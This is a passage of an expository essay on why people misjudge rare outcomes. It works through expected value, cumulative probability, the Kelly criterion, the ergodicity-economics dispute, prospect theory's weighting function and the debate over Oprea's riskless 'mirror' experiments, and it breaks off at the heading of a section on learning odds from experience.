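# Why people misjudge frequent small successes and rare life-changing outcomes

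## Frequent small gains, rare large outcomes and the arithmetic of repeated choices

People have particular trouble estimating the chances of rare events and making choices that depend on them. In laboratory studies, a rare event usually means an outcome with a chance of 20% or less on any one occasion, though many of the events that matter outside the laboratory have chances far below 1%. Some choices, such as building on a flood plain or riding a motorcycle without a helmet, turn out well almost every time but occasionally end in a very large loss. Others, such as buying lottery tickets or investing in start-up companies, fail almost every time but occasionally bring a windfall.

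Rare outcomes tend to influence people's choices too much when they know the stated odds or when an event is vivid, and too little when they go by their own run of ordinary results. Psychologists call the difference between choices made from stated odds and choices made from observed outcomes the description-experience gap. Calling either tendency an error requires some idea of what a sound choice would be, and much of that comes from arithmetic.

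### Two mirror-image gambles

Gamble L pays +1 with probability 0.99 and −150 with probability 0.01. Gamble W is its mirror image: −1 with probability 0.99 and +150 with probability 0.01. The unit could be a dollar or a thousand dollars. To find the expected value, which is the average result per choice, multiply each outcome by its probability and add:

L: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−150) = −0.51

W: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 150 = +0.51

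Over a very long run, then, a player of L loses about half a unit per play and a player of W gains about as much. Yet L has a frequency of success of 99%, compared with 1% for W. Frequency of success is the share of occasions on which a choice turns out well, regardless of how large the gains and losses are. It ranks the gambles differently from the average payoff because the payoffs are skewed, meaning that one side of the distribution stretches much further from the average than the other. The longer side is towards losses in L (negative skew) and towards gains in W (positive skew).

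In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, the former options trader Nassim Taleb gives a purer example, using two skewed distributions that are mirror images of each other and both average exactly zero. One produces a gain two times out of three and the other one time in three, so ranking them by success rate would suggest a large difference even though their averages are equal. Taleb accepts judging by frequency when payoffs have fixed limits, but thinks it is misleading in venture capital and other fields where a few winners take nearly everything. L and W are the easy case because their payoffs have fixed limits, whereas with open-ended payoffs the next outcome can be larger than all previous outcomes combined.

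Even in the easy case a personal record can mislead for a long time. The cumulative probability of an event is the chance that it happens at least once over many occasions. If the chance on each occasion is p, the chance of escaping once is 1 − p. The chance of escaping n times in a row, when the occasions are independent, is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which leaves

cumulative probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

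For L and W, with p = 0.01, 39.5% of people will have seen the rare outcome at least once after 50 plays. The other 60.5% will have won all 50 plays if they played L, or lost all 50 if they played W.

| Plays | People who have never met the rare outcome | Players of L who are ahead | Average total for L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | −0.51 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 60.5% | −25.5 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 36.6% | −51 |
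| 200 | 13.4% | 40.5% | −102 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 13% | −510 |
| 10,000 | practically none | under 0.1% | −5,100 |

For W, "ahead" becomes "behind" and the totals change sign. The rise between 100 and 200 plays occurs because, by 200 plays, a player of L has collected enough small gains to offset one loss of 150.

Fifty plays of L without a loss should do little to reassure someone who knows that a loss would be 150 but not how likely it is. L would break even if the chance of loss on each play were 1 in 151. At that chance, 72% of people would get through fifty plays without a loss, compared with 60% at the actual chance of 1 in 100. Such a run is nearly as likely under the bad gamble as under the neutral one, so it hardly helps to distinguish them. At the usual 5% significance level, it would take about 450 plays in a row without a loss to rule out a chance of 1 in 151 or more. Few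 people get to repeat a serious risk that often under unchanged conditions.

### Utility, judged probability and decision weight

Few people would choose by expected value alone. A loss of 150 means something different to a person who owns 200 than to one who owns 10,000. Economists account for this with utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) describes the standard theory, in which a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results to get each option's expected utility, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The theory applies even when one person makes the choice only once.

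A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. In the theory, this happens when each further unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. The logarithm is a common choice for such a utility function. Under it, every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, whether from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Someone with logarithmic utility who understands the odds turns down W, even though it is favourable, if their total wealth is 100, but accepts it if their wealth is 150.

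How likely a person thinks a rare event is can differ from how much the event influences their choices. The judged probability is the chance the person states when asked. The decision weight is the influence the outcome has on a choice, which researchers infer from what people choose. Suppose a buyer pays 3 for a ticket that has a 1% chance of winning 150, and correctly states that chance when asked. The ticket is worth its price on average only if the chance of winning is at least 2%, so the buyer is choosing as if the win were at least twice as likely as it is. Overweighting means choosing as if an outcome were more likely than it is, and underweighting means choosing as if it were less likely, whatever the person believes its probability to be.

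In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) stress the words "as if". They also note that researchers have used the overweighting of small chances to explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, although a ticket adds risk and insurance reduces it. This overweighting is a central assumption of prospect theory, the best-known psychological model of choice under stated odds. The explanation works for both purchases because the rare outcome is a gain in one and a loss in the other. However, saying that the ticket buyer overweights the win assumes that each unit of money is worth about the same to the buyer across the whole range from losing 3 to winning 150.

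### When repetition makes a good bet safer

W is a good bet that usually loses, so an obvious remedy is to play it many times. After one play 99% of people are behind, after 1,000 plays about 13% are, and after 10,000 plays fewer than one in a thousand are. By the law of large numbers, the average result per play settles towards the expected value as the plays accumulate. But the largest possible loss also grows, from 1 after one play to 10,000 after 10,000 plays.

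In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson based an argument on a bet he had offered some colleagues at lunch. They would win $200 or lose $100 on a coin toss. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected value of $5,000. The colleague would need only 34 wins to come out ahead, and the chance of getting fewer is about 1 in 2,300.

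Samuelson thought the counter-offer was a fallacy, and his proof works backwards from the last toss. Suppose a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the sequence could lead to. Then, however the first 99 tosses turned out, that person would rather skip the hundredth, so 100 bets are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to one, which the person has already refused. The sequence is almost certain to produce a gain, but that does not make it worth accepting, because a person who maximises expected utility also has to count the very large, very unlikely losses.

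Samuelson also examined the rule his colleague seemed to be following, which was to choose whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Among the gambles above, someone following this rule would choose L over doing nothing and doing nothing over W, so the rule amounts to choosing by frequency of success. Samuelson objected that anyone following it must accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would do. He also objected that the rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose X offers a small gain slightly more often than a large loss, Y is doing nothing, and Z brings a small loss slightly more often than a large gain. Someone following the rule prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But they also prefer Z to X, because Z does better unless X brings its small gain and Z its small loss together, which happens only a little more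 than a quarter of the time.

Samuelson argued that dividing a favourable bet does make it safer. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures doubles the largest loss it could suffer. If it also doubles the number of its owners, the largest loss per owner stays the same and a loss becomes less likely. By this reasoning, the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets, each risking $1 to win $2. Nearly everybody's utility is close to a straight line for stakes that small, so nearly everybody should accept.

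The theorem assumes that the person would refuse the single bet at every wealth level along the way, and Samuelson admitted in a footnote that a sequence might be worth taking if the bet became acceptable at higher wealth. Later economists constructed preferences under which a person refuses one bet but accepts many. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds that the usual preferences do not produce this pattern. He assumes that people become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer, and he rules out sequences in which they could lose more than they own. Under these conditions, a person needs more wealth to accept a larger bundle of bets. With a fairly cautious utility function, a person needs wealth of $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $475 to accept three and $580 to accept five.

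Whelan nonetheless defends the colleague's willingness to take the hundred bets and faults the refusal of the single bet. He measures caution by relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a person who cares only about expected value, 1 for logarithmic utility, and higher for more cautious people. For someone with $10,001, turning down the hundred bets would require a value above 8.5, well beyond what empirical studies find. Turning down the single bet would require a value above 48. (Whelan puts the chance of losing money on the hundred bets at 0.00004. It should be about 0.0004, but the error does not affect his conclusion.) No expected-utility maximiser of this kind could have given both of the colleague's answers. Caution about total wealth therefore cannot easily explain why a person of ordinary means would reject a small, clearly favourable bet. Whelan's guess is loss aversion, a dislike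 of losses as such.

The colleague's position could also be defended if he had been free to stop after a bad start. Whelan, citing earlier work by Christian Gollier, notes that this option would have made the sequence more attractive than the individual bets. Samuelson had excluded it by requiring him to play all hundred bets.

### Losses that multiply, ruin and the Kelly criterion

So far each play has added or subtracted a fixed amount. Investments mostly work differently, since a return applies to whatever is left after earlier gains and losses. Consider an investment that gains 1% with probability 0.99 and loses 70% with probability 0.01. On average it gains 0.29% per round (0.99% minus 0.7%). But percentage changes multiply, and to follow a product over many rounds one averages the logarithms:

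0.99 × ln(1.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.30) ≈ −0.0022

Typical wealth shrinks by about 0.22% per round. After 1,000 rounds, investors who began with 100 hold an average of about 1,800, but the median investor holds about 11. The average is so much higher because a small number of investors who had very few losses hold most of the money. About a third of all investors have more than they started with.

This doesn't show in the early results. After 50 rounds, 60% of investors, including the median investor, have had no losses and are up 64%. By round 100, the median investor has had one loss and is down about 20%.

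A favourable gamble can also ruin a player who stakes too much at once. Ruin means having nothing left to stake, or too little to carry on. Someone who owns 50 units and plays W one unit at a time goes broke before the first windfall with probability 0.99⁵⁰, the same 60% as before, even though every play has a positive expected value.

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, John Kelly (1956), an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake when betting at even money on tips received over an unreliable wire. If the tips are right 60% of the time, betting everything on every tip maximises expected capital, which grows by 20% per bet, but the first wrong tip leaves the gambler broke. After ten bets, about one gambler in 165 has 1,024 times the starting sum and the rest have nothing. Kelly proposed betting a fixed fraction of current capital, chosen to maximise the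 average logarithm of capital after each bet. At even money that fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 20%, and capital then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. With probability one, a gambler who uses this fraction eventually gets ahead of one who uses any other fixed fraction, and stays ahead.

For a simple bet at other odds, the Kelly criterion sets the stake, as a share of wealth, at the edge divided by the odds. W has an edge of 0.51 per unit staked and pays 150 to 1, so the Kelly stake is 0.34% of one's wealth. A person who stakes 1% of wealth on W each time has a positive expected gain on every play but typically gets poorer, by about 0.08% per play. According to *Optimal Betting*, a 2025 paper on the risks of the Kelly strategy, over-betting can lead to ruin in the long run, while under-betting only slows growth. Because over-betting is much more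 harmful, there is a reason to err on the low side when the chance of the windfall is uncertain, as it nearly always is outside a casino.

The "long run" in these results can be very long. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation in which 1,000 investors each started with $1,000 and made 700 successive bets. Every bet had a 14% edge, and the chances of winning ranged from 19% to 57%.

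| Strategy | Worst result | Median result | Investors who finished ahead | Investors who finished above $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Kelly stake | $18 | $17,269 | 870 of 1,000 | 166 of 1,000 |
| Half the Kelly stake | $145 | $8,043 | 954 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |

One investor made 700 favourable bets, sized them by the Kelly formula and lost 98% of the money. Ziemba, who favours the Kelly approach, cites this case in conceding Samuelson's point that no number of favourable bets guarantees a good result. Halving the stake gives up most of the very large gains, but it cuts the share of investors who don't end with more than they started with from 13% to under 5%.

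### The dispute over long-run growth

Kelly maximised the logarithm of capital because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He did not claim that anyone's utility is logarithmic. Some physicists have since based a general theory of choice on this idea. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) proposed valuing a gamble by the growth of wealth over time, without a utility function. They argued that an expected value averages over many parallel players, while a real person lives through a single sequence. Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average across players equals its average over time, and this research programme is called ergodicity economics.

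The standard example is a fair coin that raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% per toss, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per toss. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, say that a person who maximises expected wealth accepts this gamble, which will almost surely impoverish them if they go on long enough. They also show that maximising long-run growth is the same as maximising expected wealth when gains and losses come in fixed amounts, and the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility when they come as percentages. Other ways for wealth to evolve correspond to other utility functions. On this view, what looks like timidity may be a correct response to the way a person's wealth grows.

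Nobody in the dispute contests the arithmetic. Economists object to the step from "this grows fastest" to "this is what a person should choose". Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, works through an investor who divides money between a risky fund and a safe one. The share in the risky fund that maximises growth is

(μ − r) / σ²

where μ is the risky fund's expected return, r the safe return and σ the volatility. The share that maximises expected utility is the same expression divided by the investor's relative risk aversion, so the two agree only when that equals 1, the logarithmic case. With an expected return of 6%, a safe return of 2% and a volatility of 20%, the growth-maximiser puts everything in the risky fund, and an investor with a risk aversion of 2 puts in half. This is also Ziemba's "half Kelly". The second investor will very probably end up poorer, and has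 bought safety with the difference.

Doctor and colleagues go further, with a case where the option with higher average growth is plainly worse. A person has $10,000 and three rounds to play. Option A always divides wealth by 1,000 in each round. Option B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. A has much higher average growth because B's rare loss is so large. Over three rounds, however, A leaves less than a cent, while B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. The example is extreme and does not refute the claim about what happens over unlimited time, but it shows that the claim cannot settle a choice repeated only a few times, as important choices often are.

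Some experimental evidence suggests that people adjust their choices to maximise growth. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019) had people choose among gambles that added or subtracted money, and among gambles that multiplied it. Participants were more risk-averse when the gambles multiplied money, close to the level that would maximise growth. Doctor and colleagues, writing about an early version of the study, doubt that growth maximisation explains the result. Each participant made 312 choices per condition between fifty-fifty gambles, and only ten of those choices counted towards the payment. Multiplied outcomes are also much harder to work out than added ones, so people who dislike odds they cannot calculate would have become more cautious too. The result is consistent with growth maximisation but doesn't rule out other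 explanations.

The dispute has continued. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay argue that ergodicity economics is the old growth criterion with a new metaphysical justification, and that no general theory of choice can leave out psychology. Peters and ten co-authors answered in their *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* that Ford and Kay had misread the theory. Ford and Kay stood by their criticism in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*.

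Kelly had already written that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune. He added that a gambler who may bet one dollar a week, and may not reinvest the winnings, should maximise expected value. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), Samuelson conceded that someone who maximises growth will almost surely end up richer than he does, but he still preferred to act on his own taste for risk. Maximising growth is a good guide for someone who reinvests over a great many rounds and can wait, but it does not replace utility for anyone else.

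### When a choice counts as a mistake

Suppose a person who owns 200 faces a 1% chance of losing 150 and can insure against the loss for 2. The expected loss is only 1.5, so the buyer loses money on average by insuring. With logarithmic utility, this person should still pay up to 2.75, while someone with the same utility function who owns 10,000 should pay no more than 1.51. An observer who saw only the purchase and assumed that the buyer cared about expected value would conclude that the buyer had treated a 1% chance as 1.33% or more. That conclusion would be false for the poorer buyer. Refusing W can be defended in the same way, since a person who needs all their money for next month's rent has good reason to decline a bet that fails 99 times in 100.

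L is harder to excuse because it loses on average and also adds risk. No risk-averse person who knows the odds and bears the whole loss would accept it for the money. But someone who owns 20 and can walk away from any further debt would gain 1 with probability 0.99 and lose 20 with probability 0.01, which is worth +0.79 per play. People who seem to overlook the rare disaster may therefore have correctly calculated that others will bear part of the loss.

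A rare choice, then, does not prove misjudgement by itself. The plainest evidence of error is a probability estimate that is wrong given what the person could have known. Experiments can supply a second kind. If researchers randomly assign people to two groups, wealth and tastes are alike on average. If both groups then have equivalent information about the same gamble but choose differently because it was presented in different forms, differences in what they can afford to lose do not explain it. A third kind comes from calibration like Whelan's, where a choice makes sense only for someone with a relative risk aversion of 48 or more, and hardly anyone is that cautious about anything else. The result of the gamble is poor evidence either way, because about 13% of the people who play L a thousand times finish ahead, and they chose no better than the rest.

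## Experiments in which people are told the odds

The simplest way to find out how much a rare outcome influences a choice is to tell people its probability and ask them to choose. Psychologists call this a decision from description. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based prospect theory, which they introduced in 1979, on answers to questions of this kind. They offered people either a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds or 5 pounds for certain. Both options are worth 5 pounds on average, and 72% chose the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83% chose the certain loss of 5 pounds.

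Preferences reversed when the outcomes were likely. Given a choice between 3,000 pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of participants took the certain amount. When the same amounts were losses, 92% took the gamble. In both cases the majority gave up 200 pounds of expected value. The money was hypothetical throughout.

### The fourfold pattern

Prospect theory differs from expected utility theory in two ways. First, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than by their total wealth. Each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Second, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability.

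Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured both parts with 25 graduate students, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list narrowed the range to find the sure amount the student valued the same as the gamble. Each student received $25 whatever they chose. A choice counted as risk-seeking if the student valued the gamble above its expected value.

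| | Chance of 10% or less | Chance of 50% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gains | 78% of choices risk-seeking | 88% risk-averse |
| Losses | 80% risk-averse | 87% risk-seeking |

This is the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts. Their individual answers were much less consistent, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between the values they gave the same gambles in two sessions.

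### The weighting function, worked through

To summarise the decision weights, Tversky and Kahneman used a formula with one adjustable number, g:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median student had a g of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, 0.01^0.61 is 0.0603 and 0.99^0.61 is 0.9939. Their sum is 1.0541, and raising it to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.0903. The weight is therefore 0.0603 / 1.0903, or about 0.055. The same steps with a g of 0.69 give a weight of 0.040 for a 1% chance of a loss.

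| Stated chance | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

The curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this shape to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability matters less the further it is from impossibility or certainty. Going from no chance to 10% therefore matters more than going from 30% to 40%.

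To value a whole gamble, the theory also needs the value function. For the median student, a gain of x was worth x^0.88 and a loss of x was worth −2.25 × x^0.88. (The 1992 version applies the weights to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount. That makes no difference when a gamble has only one gain and one loss.) Gamble L, with its rare loss of 150, and its mirror image W then come out as

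L: 0.912 × 1 − 0.040 × 2.25 × 150^0.88 ≈ 0.91 − 7.34 = −6.43

W: 0.055 × 150^0.88 − 0.945 × 2.25 × 1 ≈ 4.54 − 2.13 = +2.42

The theory thus predicts that people reject L and accept W, as someone guided by expected value would. The predictions differ for a ticket that costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 80. Someone guided by expected value would refuse the ticket because it loses 0.2 on average. But in the theory, the net win of 79 adds 2.58 to the ticket's value and the likely loss of 1 subtracts 2.13, so it predicts that people buy the ticket, as they do lottery tickets.

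The weights matter more for W than for L. With true probabilities in place of the weights, the model predicts that people would reject L (−0.86), because losses hurt so much, and would also reject W (−1.41). A person who turns down L may therefore judge a 1% chance accurately, but in this model only overweighting can make W acceptable.

With the same numbers, a person would pay up to 3.8 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 150, while the buyer with logarithmic utility who owned 200 would pay at most 2.75.

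### Very small stated chances

L and W lie outside the range in which the formula is known to work. Tversky and Kahneman called it a good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

The data behind the formula are already irregular at 1%. Doubling a possible gain from $200 to $400 raised the median student's valuation of a 1% chance of winning it only from $10 to $12, where the formula gives about $7 and $15. Doubling a possible loss from $200 to $400 raised what the median student would have paid to escape a 1% chance of it from $3 to $14, where the formula gives about $5 and $10. At much smaller probabilities, the formula becomes hard to believe. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of a gain as if it were a 1 in 4,600 chance.

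Experiments on insurance suggest why no smooth curve fits well here. In 1977 Paul Slovic and colleagues offered people insurance against losses that differed in size and probability but had the same expected loss. More people insured against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, the opposite of what would happen if they overweighted small probabilities. One explanation is that people have a threshold of concern and treat any probability below it as zero, without considering the size of the loss.

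The threshold may differ from person to person. In a 1993 experiment by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, bids for insurance against a 1% risk formed two clusters, one at zero and the other far above the expected loss. The average weight in such a group may not match any individual's. If half the people treated a 1% chance as zero and the other half as 8%, the average would be 4%, the weight in the table.

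People who overweight a rare risk need a different remedy from people who neglect it. Those who overweight it don't need a more alarming description, but those who neglect it might respond if its probability were stated over many years, which makes the number larger.

### The chance of losing at all

People also seem to care how often they will lose, not only how much. Prospect theory has no separate term for how often people lose, so under the theory, changing a very small gain to a very small loss should hardly change the value of a gamble.

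In *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, Zeisberger (2022) asked 141 students, one in twenty of whom played for real money, to choose between two gambles. Each had four equally likely outcomes, so none was rare. The first gamble paid −45, +0.50, +1 or +52 euros, and the second paid −40, −1, −0.50 or +56. The second has the higher expected value (3.63 against 2.13), and its value is also higher under prospect theory with the 1992 parameter estimates. But 68.8% of the students chose the first, which loses money 25% of the time, compared with 75% for the second.

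Zeisberger then moved the small middle outcomes so that both gambles had the same chance of loss. The share choosing the first gamble fell to 41.8% when both lost 75% of the time, and was 51.1% when both lost 25% of the time. These changes also cut the second gamble's advantage in expected value from 1.50 to about 0.63. That alone should have made the first gamble more popular.

People kept this preference when they made the same choice repeatedly. In another of Zeisberger's experiments, 47 participants knew the odds and chose between two similar gambles 50 times, seeing the result each time. They picked the one that lost less often 74% of the time in the first ten rounds and 73% in the last ten. A third group of 74 decided how much of their money to invest in a single risky asset over 25 rounds. Towards the end, those whose asset lost a quarter of the time invested 68% of their wealth in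 it, while those whose asset lost three quarters of the time invested 39%, even though their asset's expected return was more than four times as high (1.63% per round against 0.38%).

A week later Zeisberger asked this third group how much they would have expected to end up with if they had started with 20 Swiss francs and invested everything in every round. The median answer was 24.5 francs for the asset with few losses, where the correct figure was 22.0, and 23.0 francs for the other, where it was 29.9. So at least part of the preference comes from misjudging how much the two assets would earn, not from a dislike of losing.

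One way to model the dislike is to add a fixed penalty, multiplied by the total chance of losing. For W, which loses 99 times in 100, this counteracts the overweighting of the windfall. A penalty of about 2.4, slightly more than the 2.25 that a loss of 1 subtracts in prospect theory, makes W unattractive, so a person could overweight the windfall and still turn W down. It is uncertain how general the effect is. Zeisberger cites a 2015 study in which Enrico Diecidue and colleagues asked people for the sure amount they considered equal to a gamble and found no special aversion to the chance of loss.

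### Overweighting without any risk

Two people can give a 1% chance the same excessive weight, one because they enjoy hoping for the prize and the other because they have misjudged what the gamble is worth. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) removed the risk from the choices to separate a taste for risk from a mistake.

His participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, ten boxes held $25 each and the rest were empty. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter would open all the boxes, add up the money and divide it by 100, so the same set paid $2.50 for certain. Valuing the mirror at anything other than $2.50 is a mistake regardless of how someone feels about risk, because the payment is certain.

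On average, the 184 people in the main online sample overvalued the mirrors when few boxes held a gain and undervalued them when most did. For losses, they did the reverse. This familiar fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and people who showed it strongly in one also tended to show it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62.

Oprea concludes that much apparent probability weighting arises because valuing anything made up of many parts takes effort, so people make a rough estimate instead. The pattern was stronger among people who answered quickly, gave inconsistent answers or did badly on a short reasoning test. Simplifying the arithmetic by using four boxes instead of a hundred made little difference. The pattern was weaker, for both lotteries and mirrors, among university students playing for five times the money. Oprea claims that valuations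 of lotteries are an unreliable guide to people's real attitudes to risk, not that people have no such attitudes.

### The dispute over the mirrors

In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data, and Simonsohn summarised their case on the research blog Data Colada. Before valuing the boxes, participants had answered multiple-choice questions about how lotteries and mirrors paid out, and 75% had got at least one wrong. Among the 25% who got every question right, the median valuation of a mirror was its expected value, while the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

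Simonsohn also counted participants who gave incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance of the same amount. They made up 21% of Oprea's sample, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those in Oprea's sample who had made no errors on the questions, 12.4% gave incoherent valuations.

Careless answers can look just like probability weighting. Suppose answers can run from $0 to $25, and a fifth of participants answer at random, averaging $12.50, while the rest value every mirror correctly. The overall mean for the $2.50 mirror is then 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, an apparent weight of 18% for a 10% chance. For the $22.50 mirror, the mean is $20.50, an apparent weight of 82% for a 90% chance. The 18% is close to Tversky and Kahneman's figure of 18.6% for a 10% chance, although nobody in the example overweights anything. The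 median stays at the correct value for both mirrors.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that their result depended on switching from means to medians. Among people who made no errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still followed the fourfold pattern, and about three quarters of the wrong valuations were off in the direction prospect theory predicts. The correlation between valuations of mirrors and lotteries, on which his main argument had rested, was also about as strong in this group. He added that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that error rates dropped sharply as people worked through them.

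Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defended the median as a better description of what people did than the mean. He resampled the data 150 times, and for most mirrors the median was the same every time. Only about 3% of the people who made no errors valued the $2.50 mirror near the group's mean.

The mistakes do mostly go in one direction, as Oprea says, but random answers would too. On a scale from $0 to $25, 90% of the possible answers are too high for a mirror worth $2.50, and 75% are too high for one worth $6.25. Three quarters of the mistakes going in one direction could therefore reflect either a shared rule of thumb or inattention. The correlation between answers about mirrors and lotteries is also ambiguous, because someone who answers carelessly about one probably answers carelessly about the other.

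Choices between two options are a cleaner test, because random answers push the results towards an even split rather than towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. Guessing can't have produced the majorities of 72% and 83% in 1979. The evidence on mirrors conflicts. According to Simonsohn, an experiment by Wu found more risk-seeking for unlikely gains than for likely ones when people chose between lotteries, but no such difference when they chose between mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

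*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, with over 4,000 people. They covered aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a safer option but switch to a riskier one when the chances of winning in both shrink by the same factor. Both patterns also appeared in riskless versions of the tasks, mainly because people mistook them for risky ones. When a red box on the screen reminded participants that a task involved no risk, the patterns weakened sharply in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the risky ones. The experiments did not test the fourfold pattern, but they make confusion a more likely explanation of Oprea's results with mirrors.

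Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, objects to the argument even if the data are sound. Kahneman and Tversky never presented probability weighting as rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also took their principles from the way people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, so they did not confine them to risk. Finding the same pattern in a riskless task would therefore support prospect theory. Wakker thinks better experiments will find it there.

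The disagreement is partly about what "preference" means. Oprea uses it for what would be best for a person by that person's own standards, while economists usually mean whatever the person chooses. In Oprea's sense, overweighting could be a mistake even if prospect theory predicted every choice correctly. The mirrors' poor results remove one argument that overweighting is a mistake, but they don't prove that it is a taste.

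### Noisy mental coding of probabilities

According to other theories, the distortion arises earlier, in how the mind represents a probability. In these theories, the brain stores a noisy version of each number and corrects for the noise by drawing on what it expects. Suppose someone gives nine-tenths of the weight to a stated chance and one-tenth to an expectation of 50%. A stated 1% then becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, close to prospect theory's 5.5%. But the same calculation turns a stated 0% into 5%, which doesn't match behavior, because people do not treat impossible prizes as possible.

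Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, offer a way around this problem. In their model the mind forms the best estimate it can from a noisy signal, and three forces move that estimate away from the true probability:

- No estimate can lie below 0 or above 1, so errors near either end push it inwards.
- Where the mind codes some probabilities more finely than others, the estimate shifts towards the coarsely coded ones. The same amount of noise covers a wider span of probabilities on that side.
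- The estimate moves towards probabilities that the person has met often.

The first force is strongest at probabilities of 0 and 1, where the weighting curve shows no distortion. Tong and colleagues therefore argue that the second force must cause most of the distortion. For that to happen, the mind must code probabilities near 0 and 1 most precisely and those in the middle least precisely.

Tong and colleagues compared models of how precisely people represent different probabilities, using data from 86 people who had estimated the percentage of dots of one colour in a mixed display. Some models assumed equal precision for all probabilities, or precision matched to how common each probability was. A model whose pattern of precision was fitted to the data did best, with high precision near 0% and 100% and low precision in the middle. The same pattern appeared in data on lottery prices and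 on choices between gambles. In a new experiment, they drew most of the dot percentages from two separate ranges. People's expectations moved towards those ranges, but the pattern of precision stayed the same.

The dot experiments involve neither money nor risk, so they are consistent with Wakker's view that the distortion is a general feature of perception. Estimating a proportion at a glance is harder than reading "1%" on a page, though. The lottery data suggest that something similar happens with printed numbers, but a model can fit people's choices well even if they don't misperceive the numbers.

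The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | A riskless mirror that people understand | What should change the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A taste for or against risk | Valued correctly | Removing the risk |
| Avoiding the effort of valuation | Often misvalued | Higher stakes and more careful thought |
| Careless answers | Valued correctly by attentive people | A different range of possible answers, or a choice between two options |
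| Noisy coding | Misvalued if the proportion is misperceived | The probabilities a person has met recently |

The first two columns of evidence, from attentive participants and from choices between two options, suggest that careless answering doesn't fully explain the lottery results and that effort doesn't fully explain the mirror results. The most specific prediction comes from noisy coding, which implies that showing people a different mix of probabilities should change how they value the same lottery. None of the four explanations readily accounts for why some people bid nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a loss while others bid several times what the loss would cost them on average.

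## Experiments in which people learn the odds from outcomes

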